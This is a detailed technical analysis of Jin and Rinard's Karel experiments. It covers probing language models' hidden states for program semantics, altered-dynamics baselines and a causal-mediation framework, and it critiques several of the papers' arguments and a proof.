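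The model's programs also tended to be shorter than the random programs used to generate the tests. In the 2023 version, where the training programs had one to eight actions, the model's programs averaged about 1.6 actions and the random ones about 2.5. Jin and Rinard took this as evidence that the model was doing more than imitating its training data. For instance, information about what each turn does would help the model leave out a left turn followed by a right turn, since the two cancel out.

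But greedy decoding favours short programs anyway. Random sampling produces a particular six-action program once in 15,625 draws of that length, and a particular ten-action program less than once in nine million. If both solve the same puzzle, the short one is far more common in the training data, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would still often generate it. Jin and Rinard accept that greedy decoding explains part of the difference. I would therefore put little weight on program length and more on the hidden states.

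### Probing for the states in between

Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden states for their probes while it wrote its own programs. In the 2023 version, the only labels were the directions the robot faced in each of the five grids. The revised version added the robot's position and whether it faced an obstacle. Jin and Rinard trained the probes on 100,000 recorded runs and scored them on runs from new puzzles.

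A probe's overall score was the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three labels:

score = (position × direction × obstacle)^(1/3)

For states after five actions, the linear probe scored 60.1% on position, 51.5% on direction and 76.0% on obstacles, with a geometric mean of 61.7%. A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when the accuracies are uneven, so a good result on one label can't fully make up for a bad result on another.

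At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2% overall, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and an MLP with two scored 82.3%. Most of the gap between the linear probe and the larger MLP came from direction. After five actions, the larger MLP scored 87.1% on direction, against 51.5% for the linear probe, but on obstacles it was only about four points ahead. The language model may have encoded direction in a form that only an MLP can decode, or the MLP may have counted the turns itself, which a linear probe can't do.

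Jin and Rinard also tracked the scores during training. In the 2023 version, the linear probe started at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four directions, and improved along with the model's programs. A linear fit to probe accuracy explained 96.8% of the variation in program correctness across checkpoints. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be strongly correlated. The probe's improvement does show that its success depended on training, so the untrained features described in the previous section can't fully explain it. But training could still have taught the model to keep a better record of the text.

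### States the program has not reached

Even the "current" state in these experiments is one action ahead of the text. Each hidden state from which the model chooses an action is labeled with the grid as it will be after that action. With greedy decoding this is a fair task, since the hidden state determines the next action.

In the 2023 version, Jin and Rinard also trained linear probes to predict the robot's direction one and two actions further ahead. These probes also improved with training, and their accuracy was almost as closely correlated with program correctness (R² of 0.919 and 0.900). A probe might have predicted these later directions by detecting the current one and guessing from it. Three of the five actions leave the direction unchanged, so guessing that it stays the same should be right about 60% of the time for one action ahead.

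To check, Jin and Rinard calculated how well anyone could predict the later directions from the true current direction alone:

| | Best guess from the current direction | Probe, when right about the current direction |
|---|---|---|
| One action ahead | 62.2% | 68.4% |
| Two actions ahead | 40.7% | 61.0% |

They concluded that the model represents the meaning of actions it has not yet written, much as a speaker knows what they want to say before choosing the words.

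A simpler possibility is that the probe picked up the future direction from the model's representation of the prompt. The prompt shows the final grids, and the model's programs in that version were very short, so the state one or two actions ahead was often the final state. The best-guess calculation doesn't rule this out, because it uses only the current direction. The longer programs in the revised version reduce the problem, but the last few states of any program are still close to the final grid.

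Another result links the probe's success more directly to the model's own choices. Jin and Rinard made the model process the random programs used to generate the tests instead of the programs it would have written. By the end of training, the probes were less accurate on these random programs, especially for current and future states. That makes sense if the hidden states contain information about the model's next action, since they can't contain information about one chosen at random.

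### Testing for a syntactic record

These results do not rule out that the model records only the program's syntax. According to MIT News, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who must find the robot's movements in a pile of data. If the pile contains only the instructions, a clever analyst could still work out the right movements by following them.

Control tasks can't detect this, so Jin and Rinard kept the language model and its hidden states the same and changed what the actions mean. They ran the programs again under the new meanings, relabelled the hidden states with the results, and trained a new probe. If the hidden states contain only a record, the new probe should do about as well as the old one, since it only has to learn new meanings for the actions. If they contain the robot's true states, the new probe has to convert those into the states of a different world, which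 should be harder.

The test is only fair if the new meanings are no more complicated than the old ones. Jin and Rinard therefore reassigned existing meanings and didn't invent new ones, such as moving two cells at once. They used two alternatives, called flip and adversarial:

| Action | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| move | move | turn left |
| turnLeft | turn right | turn right |
| turnRight | turn left | move |
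| putMarker | put marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick marker | turn right |

Under the true dynamics (the rules by which actions change the grid), the six-action program from earlier leaves the robot in column 4 of row 4, facing right. Under the flip dynamics, the robot follows the mirror image of that path and ends in column 4 of row 6, also facing right. Under the adversarial dynamics, it turns on the spot for five actions and then moves down one row, ending in column 3 of row 6.

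These were the results for the current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Score, true dynamics | Drop under flip | Drop under adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 5.9 points | 10.1 points |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 2.3 points | 12.4 points |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |

All six drops are in the direction that Jin and Rinard predicted. If the hidden states contained only a record, and all three sets of rules were equally easy to learn, there should have been no drops.

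The flip drops are small, but flip is a demanding comparison. If the robot has made an even number of turns, swapping left and right doesn't change its final direction, since two left turns and two right turns both leave it facing backwards. In random programs, the true and flipped direction labels are therefore identical slightly more than half the time and exact opposites otherwise. A probe that can find the true direction needs only a small correction to find the flipped one. More flexible probes should learn this correction more easily, and the drops do shrink from the linear probe to the larger MLP.

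The timing also fits, since the flip drop was close to zero during the babbling phase and became clearly positive only around the last phase, when the model was learning to write correct programs. The adversarial drop was erratic early in training and often negative, meaning the probe did better on the false dynamics. Jin and Rinard suggest this happened because some collections of programs are easier to trace under one set of rules than under the other. The model wrote the programs itself, so the collection changed as it learned.

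The larger MLP still reached about 76% under the adversarial dynamics, which play no part in the language model's training. The probe must have done much of the computation itself, either by converting true states or by following a record, so the 82.3% on the true dynamics is much less impressive than it looks.

#### Removing the final grids

Jin and Rinard repeated the test with every final grid in the prompt replaced by an empty one. They also ran the model on the original random programs. The training data contained no prompts like these, and the model could no longer infer from the prompt where the robot would end up.

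The larger MLP still scored 82.5% on the state just before the next action, but only 63.8% on the state just after it, because the next action was now random. For that later state, the adversarial drops remained, at 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points for the three probes, while the flip drops nearly disappeared, at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Perhaps the probes could mirror the true states, as Jin and Rinard's account of flip would suggest. Or the original flip drops may have come partly from the final grids, which show where the true dynamics lead and so favour a probe trained on those dynamics.

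Under the adversarial dynamics, the linear probe's accuracy after two actions, without the final grids, dropped by 25 points on direction, less than four on position and about one on obstacles. Four of the five actions turn the robot under these dynamics, compared with two under the true ones, so direction may just have become harder to follow. Jin and Rinard later acknowledged this flaw.

### Testing for retrieval

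The language model might also have recalled the intermediate states from training instead of computing them. The state after the first two actions of a long program is the final state of the program containing only those two actions, and that shorter program might have been in the training data.

The revised experiment excludes this for the early states. Every training program had at least six actions, so the training text never showed the result of running only one to five. The test programs had one to ten. Jin and Rinard compared the probes' accuracy at different depths, meaning after different numbers of actions:

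| Actions so far | Direction, linear | Direction, larger MLP | Position, linear | Position, larger MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 86.8% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 87.1% | 60.1% | 74.9% |
| 6 | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

The probes did well on states that the training text never showed, so retrieval can't account for all of their success. Position became harder to recover as the programs went on, with hardly any change at six actions, where retrieval becomes possible. Jin and Rinard point out that this is expected if the model follows the program step by step, since mistakes accumulate. The high scores at the start are less informative because only one of the five actions can move the robot, so after a single random action it is still in its starting cell at least 80% of the time.

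The results for direction show signs of retrieval. The linear probe's accuracy rose by more than eight points between five and six actions, but this gain had disappeared by eight actions. The final direction depends only on the starting direction and the program, not on obstacles, so it is comparatively easy to look up. The size of the corpus fits this explanation. If the 500,000 programs were spread evenly over the five lengths, there were about 100,000 of each length, enough to include nearly all of the 15,625 possible six-action programs but at most about a quarter of the 390,625 possible eight-action programs.

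Even if the language model doesn't retrieve the states, the probe might compute them, since it had labelled examples from every depth. Ruling this out again requires the changed dynamics. By the end of training, the probes did better on the true dynamics than on either alternative, at both early and late depths. The flip drop was close to zero after one action, when the true and flipped states are usually the same, and grew up to five actions. It then shrank, although retrieval should have made it larger, because retrieved states would follow the true dynamics. Jin and Rinard concluded that the language model does some retrieval but also represents what the programs mean.

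The results make it unlikely that the model records only syntax, but they don't show how much the language model contributed. A drop of ten points could reflect what the model learned, the difficulty of the new dynamics, or both, and the experiment has no way to separate them. It also doesn't show whether the model relies on these representations when it writes a program. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model doing so, but that the experiments were not designed to test it.

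## Describing the training text with a causal model

Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of the actions without a formal account of which alternative rules make a fair comparison. *Latent Causal Probing* starts with a structural causal model (SCM) of the training text, which specifies the variables that produced the text and which of them are observable in it. One can then ask which values of the other variables a learner could infer from the text alone.

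### The causal model of the Karel corpus

Call the starting grid s₀, the actions p₁ to pₙ, and the state after i actions sᵢ. The starting grid and the actions are exogenous, because a random generator picks them. Each later state has two causes, the state before it and the action just taken:

sᵢ = f(pᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

The function f represents the dynamics. The final state sₙ is observed because the text includes it, while s₁ to sₙ₋₁ are latent. The same variable can be latent in one program and observed in another. For example, the text includes s₆ if the program stops after six actions, but not if it continues.

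The missing arrows are also claims about how the text was generated. No arrow runs from the starting grid to the actions, because the generator picks the program independently of the grid. No arrow runs from an action to an earlier state, and the past affects the future only through the current state. These claims are true by construction. Nobody could say the same of an SCM for ordinary English. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, Jin (2024) gives this kind of control as a main reason for working with programs, where syntax and meaning are cleanly separate.

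The order of the text differs from the causal order, since the language model processes the final grid before the actions that produced it. (*Latent Causal Probing* describes one pair of grids per program, not the five of the earlier experiments.)

### Why intermediate states help with prediction

Jin and Rinard argue that information about the second-to-last state could help a model trained to predict the last action. If the robot is one cell short of its final position and facing it, the last action is probably "move". If the robot is already in its final position but faces up when it should face right, the last action must be "turnRight".

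The benefit is easiest to calculate for the tenth action, which is always the last. If no obstacle is ahead, comparing s₉ with the final grid identifies a move or a turn with certainty. It can't distinguish "putMarker" from "pickMarker", because the robot hides any markers in its own cell. A learner that knew s₉ would therefore identify three of the five actions and guess between the other two, for an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. With an obstacle ahead, a blocked move also looks like a marker action, and the accuracy falls to 60%. A learner that ignored the grids would be right 20% of the time.

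In general, once it is clear that pₙ is the last action,

P(pₙ | s₀, p₁, …, pₙ₋₁, sₙ) = P(pₙ | sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The second-to-last state can replace the starting grid and all the earlier actions. They already determine that state, so it adds no information, but it makes the prediction much simpler. The intermediate states help less earlier in a program. After five actions, for instance, the next one might be the last, or there might be five more.

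A learner could also get some of this benefit without representing whole states. For example, tracking the robot's direction would be enough to predict a final turn. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect the learner to represent some information about the latent states, but not necessarily all of it.

A learner would first have to infer that there are intermediate states. Jin and Rinard call this latent variable induction and consider it a major challenge for causal learning, in which a learner looks for structural causal models (SCMs) that fit its observations and uses them to make predictions. They hypothesize that "language models are latent concept learners", meaning that next-token prediction leads the models to represent the latent variables behind their training text.

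### Rival dynamics

Even a learner that infers intermediate states might infer the wrong ones. Making this precise requires a hypothesis class, the set of SCMs that count as possible explanations, all with the same exogenous, latent and observed variables. For the Karel corpus, Jin and Rinard choose every acyclic SCM over the grids, actions and states. The training text rules out the SCMs that would have produced different text, but the remaining ones can still give different latent states.

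Their example is a program that begins with "putMarker" and "turnRight". Under the true dynamics, the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. Under the rival dynamics, "putMarker" makes the robot jump to a random location, and "turnRight" makes it return to its last position, put down a marker and turn right. Both produce the same state after two actions, and so the same final grid, but they give different values for s₁.

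The rival has different arrows from the true SCM as well as different rules. The robot needs a memory to return to its previous position, so s₂ depends directly on s₀. The random jump conflicts slightly with another of Jin and Rinard's assumptions, that the text and the SCM together determine every latent value. A jump to the top left corner would illustrate the same point without this conflict.

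A larger corpus would soon rule out this rival, because it would put the robot in the wrong place in the final grid whenever a program ended with "putMarker". But other rivals would fit any number of training programs. In one, the robot stands still for the first five actions and carries out all six when it gets the sixth. Since every program has at least six actions, this robot always produces the right final grid. In the six-action program from the previous section, however, it would stay in column 3 of row 5 until the last step, while the real robot moves to column 4 straight away.

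Ambiguities like this are common in causal inference. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) notes that passive observation of two variables can't show whether one causes the other or both have a hidden common cause. Knowing the graph and the form of the equations may not be enough either. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives an example of two linear models with a hidden variable that produce the same distribution of the observed variables but differ in the effect of one observed variable on the other.

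Intervening on a visible variable can settle the two-variable case. In the Karel corpus, the generator already chooses grids and actions at random, much as an experimenter would. But as long as every program had at least six actions, no choice of grid or actions would expose the robot that stands still.

### Bound and free outcomes

Jin and Rinard call a latent value free if the surviving SCMs disagree about it, and bound if they all agree. Let e be an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, which here means a particular starting grid and list of actions. Each SCM M turns e into a text M(e), and v_M(M(e)) is the value that M gives to the latent variable v for that text. The outcome (v, e) is free if the hypothesis class contains two SCMs M and M′ that both generate the training data and for which

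v_M(M(e)) ≠ v_M′(M′(e))

A free outcome still has a true value, which the simulator can supply as a label. The training text just doesn't single it out.

Jin and Rinard classify s₆ to s₁₀ as bound, because the training text shows them as the final states of programs with six to ten actions. They classify s₁ to s₅ as free. Their probing data contain programs of one to fifteen actions, and s₁₁ to s₁₅ are also free, because the training text is consistent with a robot that breaks down after its tenth action.

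The paper gives program lengths as 6 to 10 when it describes the corpus but as 5 to 9 when it explains the split. The second range is probably a mistake, since programs of 5 to 9 actions would show s₅ to s₉, not s₆ to s₁₀.

### Four ways to train and score a probe

A probe needs calibration data, on which it is trained, and measurement data, on which it is scored. Either can consist of bound or free outcomes, which gives four combinations:

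| Calibration | Measurement | Name | Question for the Karel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Bound | Deductive knowledge | Can a probe recover states at depths that the training text shows? |
| Bound | Free | Inductive bias | Does a probe trained at those depths also work at depths that the text never shows? |
| Free | Bound | Deductive bias | Does a probe trained at the unseen depths work at the seen ones? |
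| Free | Free | Inductive knowledge | Can a probe recover states at unseen depths after training on examples of them? |

"Deductive" refers to measuring bound outcomes, which follow from the training text and the hypothesis class. "Inductive" refers to measuring free outcomes, which require a learner to go beyond the text. Jin and Rinard use the term "knowledge" when calibration and measurement involve the same kind of outcome, and "bias" when the probe has to transfer from one kind to the other. In machine learning, an inductive bias is a tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. No learner can generalize without one, so "bias" does not imply a fault here.

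If a language model had learned the dynamics of the robot that stands still, the inductive knowledge test might not reveal it. The probe would train on the true states at depths one to five, so it could learn to convert the model's wrong states into the right ones, perhaps using a record of the actions. In the inductive bias test, the probe gets no labels for those depths, so it would probably predict that the robot hadn't moved, and score badly. The inductive bias test is therefore the better test of which explanation the model has learned.

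Deductive bias is harder to interpret. Jin and Rinard describe it as a test of whether the model's theories about unseen cases are consistent with the data it has observed. However, the probe could transfer in this direction just because the hidden states encode the robot in a similar form at all depths. Successful transfer would be good evidence of that shared form, but I don't see why it would show deduction.

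Transfer doesn't rule out computation by the probe either. In the example of the robot on a line, suppose the language model only stores a list of steps. A linear probe trained on lists of six to ten steps would learn to add up ten entries. It would also be right about lists of one to five steps, where the unused entries are zero. It would probably fail on lists of eleven to fifteen steps, because it couldn't have learned weights for the new entries. Success on s₁₁ to s₁₅ would therefore be stronger evidence than success on s₁ to s₅, but the free split combines them.

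The probe can't get the answer from the final grids, because Jin and Rinard replaced each one in the probing data with a copy of the starting grid.

### Did the training text cover every combination?

The classification of s₆ to s₁₀ as bound depends on what the training text contained. Jin and Rinard assume that the language model observed every combination of the exogenous variables, and justify this by the size of the corpus, 1 million samples. This can't be literally true. With five actions to choose from, the number of possible programs is

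5⁶ + 5⁷ + 5⁸ + 5⁹ + 5¹⁰ = 12,203,125

Even if no program occurred twice, the corpus could include only about 8% of them. As in the earlier corpus, coverage falls quickly with length. These are the expected results for 200,000 samples of each length:

| Actions | Possible programs | Share that occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | nearly 100% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 92% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 40% |
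| 9 | 1,953,125 | 10% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 2% |

The other range of lengths, five to nine, would reduce the number of possible programs to about 2.4 million, which is still too many.

The grids make the problem far worse. Each of the 63 cells without the robot can be empty or contain an obstacle or a marker, which allows 3⁶³, or about 10³⁰, arrangements for every position and direction of the robot. A random generator may produce some kinds of grid more often than others, but a new combination of grid and program will almost never have occurred in training.

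This matters because the hypothesis class is broad enough to include SCMs with a special rule for a single grid, such as a rule that the robot always ends up in that grid's top left corner. If that grid never occurred in training, nothing in the text contradicts the rule. So s₆ to s₁₀ are free under the formal definition for almost every new puzzle, and the bound split is nearly empty.

Testing transfer between depths six to ten and other depths is still informative, because the training text showed states only at depths six to ten. But calling the states at those depths "bound" requires a narrower hypothesis class.

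### How the split depends on the hypothesis class

An obvious way to narrow the class is to require that an action have the same meaning at every step. The real dynamics meet this requirement, since Jin and Rinard (2023) apply a single function at every step of a program in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, the revised version of their first Karel paper. A learner that assumed this would need far fewer examples, because what it learned about "turnLeft" in one program would apply to all the others. It would also no longer need to see short programs.

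To see why, let T be the unknown effect of one "turnLeft" on the robot's direction. The training text shows the effect of six left turns, T⁶, and of seven, T⁷. A robot that starts facing down faces up after six left turns and left after seven. The seventh turn starts where the sixth ended, so a single left turn must take the robot from facing up to facing left. Repeating this for the other starting directions gives the whole of T:

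T = T⁷ ∘ (T⁶)⁻¹

This formula undoes six turns and then makes seven. It works because six turns take different starting directions to different final directions, so they can be undone.

The learner can then work out the other actions from programs that consist of five left turns followed by one other action. It now knows the effect of five left turns, so it knows the state just before the last action, and the final grid shows the state just after it. (This treats the final grid as the complete state, ignoring any markers hidden under the robot.) With enough such examples, the text determines what every action does. All the states from s₁ to s₁₅ are then bound, and no free outcomes remain. The explanation in which the robot stands still is no longer possible, because it gives the first five actions a different meaning from the sixth.

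A class between these two extremes comes close to the split that Jin and Rinard use. Its SCMs keep the arrows of the true SCM and can have different rules at each step, but those rules can depend only on the robot's direction and immediate surroundings. Programs of six actions can then determine s₆, and longer programs can determine what happens at each of the next four steps, even if some long programs never occur. Nothing determines the rules after the tenth step. The robot's direction in s₁ to s₅ is also undetermined, since a rival SCM could reverse it at the first step, adapt the rules for the next four steps to match, and reverse it back at the sixth.

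Such dependence on the class is normal for latent-variable models. Researchers call the latent parts of a model identifiable if the observed data determine them, but *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) notes that the exact definition varies between models and papers. That paper's definition excludes alternative models with more latent variables than the original, partly because one can always add redundant variables.

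In the Karel experiment, the meaning of success at unseen depths depends on the class of SCMs allowed. If the class includes every acyclic SCM, a language model that represents s₁ correctly has learned the true dynamics rather than alternatives that fit its training text equally well. If actions must have constant meanings, the model has learned the only dynamics consistent with the text. The first description is probably more accurate, because the model was not given the constraint that meanings stay constant. Its architecture may have helped, since a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, which could make one rule for all steps easier to learn than a separate rule for each.

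## Separating the model's contribution from the probe's

The probe trains on the correct intermediate states whatever class of causal models you allow, so its score mixes what the language model learned with what the probe learned. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in a model's training data, gives the standard advice that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Jin and Rinard object that the usual controls lack formal guarantees, which makes it hard to know when they apply and how to interpret them. To get a guarantee, they extend the structural causal model (SCM) of the training text to cover the whole probing experiment.

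### Three paths from the dynamics to the score

Call the true dynamics M. (Strictly, M is the whole SCM behind the text, but the SCMs compared below differ only in what the actions do.) In the extended SCM, M influences the probe's accuracy along three paths:

1. Through language-model training. The dynamics determine the final grids in the training text, the text shapes the model's parameters, and the parameters determine the hidden states that the probe receives.
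2. Through probe calibration. The dynamics determine the labels on which the probe trains.
3. Through probe measurement. The dynamics determine which of the probe's answers count as correct.

Only the path through language-model training bears on what the model learned, because the paths through the labels would exist even if the model had learned nothing. The model described earlier, for example, only stores a list of left and right steps. If "left" and "right" exchanged meanings, every label would change, and a new probe would learn weights of minus one instead of one and again score 100%. The change in dynamics would alter the probe's weights but not the language model.

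A path-specific effect runs along some paths and not others. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes how to isolate one by deactivating the other paths, which means holding their inputs fixed while the cause changes everywhere else. The same paper cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, you can't estimate such an effect if the cause influences a variable that feeds both an active and a deactivated path. The extended SCM avoids this problem because training, calibration and measurement each have their own sample of grids and programs, so the three paths separate at M, before any variable could belong to two of them.

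### Cutting the path through training

To find out what the training path contributes, compare the ordinary experiment with one in which the language model trained on other dynamics, M′. The necessary indirect effect (NIE) is

NIE(M, M′) = E[accuracy | language model trained on M, probe trained and scored on M] − E[accuracy | do(language model trained on M′), probe trained and scored on M]

Taken literally, this means choosing new meanings for the actions, generating a new corpus in which the final grids follow those meanings, and training a second language model on it from scratch. You would then run both models on the same programs and train a probe on each to predict the true states. If the second model's probe were just as accurate, the original model's training on the true dynamics would have contributed nothing special to its probe's accuracy.

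A model trained on M′ is a better baseline than an untrained network because it has also learned to read grids and keep track of programs. If training mainly teaches a model to preserve its input, both trained models have that benefit, and it cancels when they are compared.

The comparison also requires a lot of training. The formula contains expected values, so a careful researcher would train several models on each set of dynamics, and each Karel model takes about eight days. Jin and Rinard consider this much training prohibitive for large pretrained models.

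Choosing the necessary effect over Pearl's natural indirect effect matters more here than it did in the umbrella example. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines natural effects using nested counterfactuals, which give the outcome under one value of the cause with the mediator as it would have been under another. Pearl's version would keep the probe on M′ and replace a language model trained on M′ with one trained on M. If language models learn the dynamics behind their text, that replacement makes the probe worse, so the effect is negative. The necessary effect keeps the probe on the true dynamics, so it is positive when the language model learns them.

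### Two probe runs instead of two language models

Let acc(A, B) be the expected accuracy when the language model trains on dynamics A and the probe trains and is scored on dynamics B. The definition above becomes

NIE(M, M′) = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

There are four possible combinations. These values are invented:

| | Probe on M | Probe on M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on M | 80% | 65% |
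| Language model trained on M′ | 60% | 80% |

The NIE is 80 − 60 = 20 points. It compares two entries in the same column, and the lower one requires a second language model. The entries in the top row require only one, because you can keep its hidden states, run the same programs under M′ in the simulator, and train a new probe on the new labels. The difference along the top row is the mediated accuracy:

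acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

Here it is 15 points. The earlier Karel experiments measured a difference of this kind when they changed the meanings of the actions. The difficulty was that a low acc(M, M′) might only mean that M′ is hard to learn for any probe. Jin and Rinard therefore call M′ a valid baseline only if it meets two conditions:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The matched condition requires that M′ be no harder to probe for than M when the language model and the probe use the same dynamics. The crossed condition requires that M′ be no harder to probe for than M when the language model was trained on the other dynamics. The invented values satisfy both conditions.

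Proposition 3.2 in their paper states that if M′ is a valid baseline and the mediated accuracy is positive, NIE(M, M′) and NIE(M′, M) are both positive. NIE(M′, M), the same effect with the roles reversed, measures how much better a probe for M′ does on a model trained on M′ than on a model trained on M.

The proof takes three lines for each effect. For NIE(M, M′):

NIE(M, M′) = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), by definition

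≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), by the crossed condition

> 0, because the mediated accuracy is positive

The middle line subtracts a number that is at least as large as before, so the result can only shrink. For NIE(M′, M):

NIE(M′, M) = acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′), by definition

≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), by the matched condition

> 0, because the mediated accuracy is positive

So the mediated accuracy is a lower bound on both effects. In the invented example, it is 15 points, and the effects are 20 and 15 points.

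The paper's proof mistakenly puts acc(M′, M) where the definition of NIE(M′, M) has acc(M, M′), which leads to the extra claim that NIE(M, M′) can never exceed NIE(M′, M). The invented values are a counterexample, since they make NIE(M, M′) 20 and NIE(M′, M) 15. The proposition doesn't depend on that claim.

#### What the matched condition is for

If you only care about the language model that was actually trained, NIE(M, M′) is the relevant effect. The proof for it never uses the matched condition, so requiring that condition seems unnecessary in this case.

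Suppose M′ is so chaotic that a language model trained on it doesn't learn to record the actions properly. A model trained on M would then have a positive NIE merely because it records the actions better. The matched condition should exclude this case, since a probe for M′'s dynamics would also do badly on the model trained on M′.

A short calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that hidden states contain only a syntactic record, and that accuracy is the quality q of the record, which depends on the training dynamics, minus a difficulty d, which depends on the probe's dynamics:

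acc(A, B) = q(A) − d(B)

If you write both conditions in this form and add them, the qualities cancel and leave d(M′) ≤ d(M). The mediated accuracy is d(M′) − d(M), so with a valid baseline, a record of this simple kind can't make it positive, however good the record is. It can be positive only if the hidden states suit the dynamics behind the training text better than they suit the alternative.

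However, both conditions refer to a language model trained on M′, so checking them directly would take the second training run that the proposition was supposed to make unnecessary. The method avoids that run only if you can establish the conditions by argument.

### Is a permutation of the actions a valid baseline?

Jin and Rinard use baselines that permute the meanings of the existing actions. They treat these baselines as valid by symmetry but don't derive the symmetry. The symmetry holds exactly for some permutations, but only probably for the one in their main experiment.

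That one, which we call C, cycles the meanings of three actions. Under C, "turnRight" turns the robot left, "turnLeft" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. The two marker actions keep their meanings.

If we take a corpus generated under C and rename each action after what it does under C, so that "turnRight" becomes "turnLeft", "turnLeft" becomes "move", and "move" becomes "turnRight", we get an ordinary corpus for the true dynamics. An untrained language model attaches no meaning to any token, so it should learn equally well from either version. Renaming therefore leaves every expected accuracy unchanged, provided that we also rename the tokens in the probing data.

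If the probe also uses C, the renaming turns its dynamics into the true ones as well. Hence

acc(C, C) = acc(M, M)

and the matched condition holds, with equality. The same reasoning works for any permutation.

If the probe uses the true dynamics, however, the renaming changes them. The token that used to be "turnRight" still turns the robot right, but its name is now "turnLeft". The old "turnLeft" still turns it left under the name "move", and the old "move" still moves it under the name "turnRight". These are the dynamics of the cycle run backwards, C⁻¹, so

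acc(C, M) = acc(M, C⁻¹)

and the crossed condition becomes

acc(M, C) ≥ acc(M, C⁻¹)

The crossed condition holds with equality when the baseline S swaps just two actions, because reversing a swap gives the same swap and so acc(S, M) = acc(M, S). The mediated accuracy then equals the NIE and is not just a lower bound. In addition to the cycle, Jin and Rinard tried two baselines of this kind, one that swaps "turnLeft" and "turnRight" and one that swaps "move" and "turnLeft".

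The crossed condition doesn't follow for the three-action cycle, because C and C⁻¹ are different dynamics. Researchers have to measure whether a probe does at least as well under C as under C⁻¹, which takes only one more probe run on the existing language model's hidden states.

#### How much the gap matters

There is some reason to expect the two scores to be close. A reflection turns left turns into right turns, so if we reflect all the grids and swap the names "turnLeft" and "turnRight", the true dynamics that the language model is trained on stay the same, but a probe that uses C becomes one that uses C⁻¹. The two scores would therefore be equal if a language model learned equally well from mirrored grids. It may not quite do so, because the training text lists a grid's cells row by row, and a reflection changes their order, so it does more than rename tokens.

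Even if the crossed condition failed, a positive result with the cycle would still mean something. Applying the renaming argument to C⁻¹ gives acc(C⁻¹, M) = acc(M, C), and therefore

acc(M, M) − acc(M, C) = acc(M, M) − acc(C⁻¹, M) = NIE(M, C⁻¹)

The mediated accuracy measured with the cycle C is exactly the NIE of the true dynamics compared with the reversed cycle, C⁻¹. A positive value shows that training on the true dynamics helped the probe more than training on C⁻¹ would have. Whether it also helped more than training on C has yet to be measured. Either comparison is enough to test the claim that training on the true dynamics made a difference.

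This argument assumes that each action is a single token, that the permuted actions are equally common in the random programs, and that training starts from random parameters that favour no token over another. The Karel model did start from random parameters. Jin and Rinard sampled the programs at random but didn't specify that all five actions were equally likely. The argument would fail for a model pretrained on English, which already associates "left" with a direction. The equalities also hold for expected accuracies, so a single trained model can deviate from them by chance.

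Renaming doesn't change a program's length, so the argument applies to any mix of seen and unseen depths in the calibration and measurement data. You can compute a mediated accuracy for each of the four combinations of bound and free outcomes. Jin and Rinard interpret a positive mediated accuracy for inductive bias as evidence that latent variables in the training text cause the model to learn representations that generalize to unseen cases.

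### Probe settings as moderators

In the extended SCM, the probe's size, its optimiser and the number of labelled examples are moderators, like the late start in the umbrella example. Researchers choose them without regard to the dynamics, so no path from M runs through them, but they affect how much the hidden states and labels contribute to the score.

The proof of Proposition 3.2 doesn't depend on the kind of probe, so the result holds for a linear probe and for a large multilayer perceptron (MLP), as long as the same settings are used for all four accuracies. An MLP that works out the robot's direction from a record of the turns can do the same with permuted turns, and the subtraction removes the accuracy it gains in both cases. Researchers therefore don't need to restrict themselves to linear probes to guard against false positives, and they can look for variables that a language model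 encodes in a form no linear probe can read.

Complex probes are safe in this sense, but they can still hide an effect. With a perfect probe and unlimited examples, any hidden state that preserves the prompt and the actions would give 100% under both dynamics, so the mediated accuracy would be zero even if the model represented the robot's state well. A probe too weak to read anything would also leave little or no difference. The test can detect an effect only with probes between these extremes, and two mediated accuracies are comparable only if the probes had the same settings. Jin and Rinard saw a mild case of this when they returned to the probe settings of their earlier paper, which had larger batches and no dropout. All four measurements still ended above zero, but two were slightly smaller.

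The baseline can also hide an effect. If the alternative dynamics only swap left and right, as the flip dynamics do, the NIE would be small even if both models had learned their dynamics perfectly, because it measures only what a model learns from one set of dynamics but not the other.

Under the proposition, Jin and Rinard therefore accept the hypothesis after one positive result from a valid baseline. The proposition has no converse, so they don't reject the hypothesis after a negative result. In practice, a researcher who tries many baselines will eventually get a positive result by luck, so the size of the result relative to the noise matters.

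### Flaws in the earlier baselines

The adversarial dynamics in the first Karel experiments didn't meet these conditions because they weren't a permutation. They made the two marker actions act as an extra left turn and an extra right turn, although under the true dynamics those actions don't affect the robot's position or direction.

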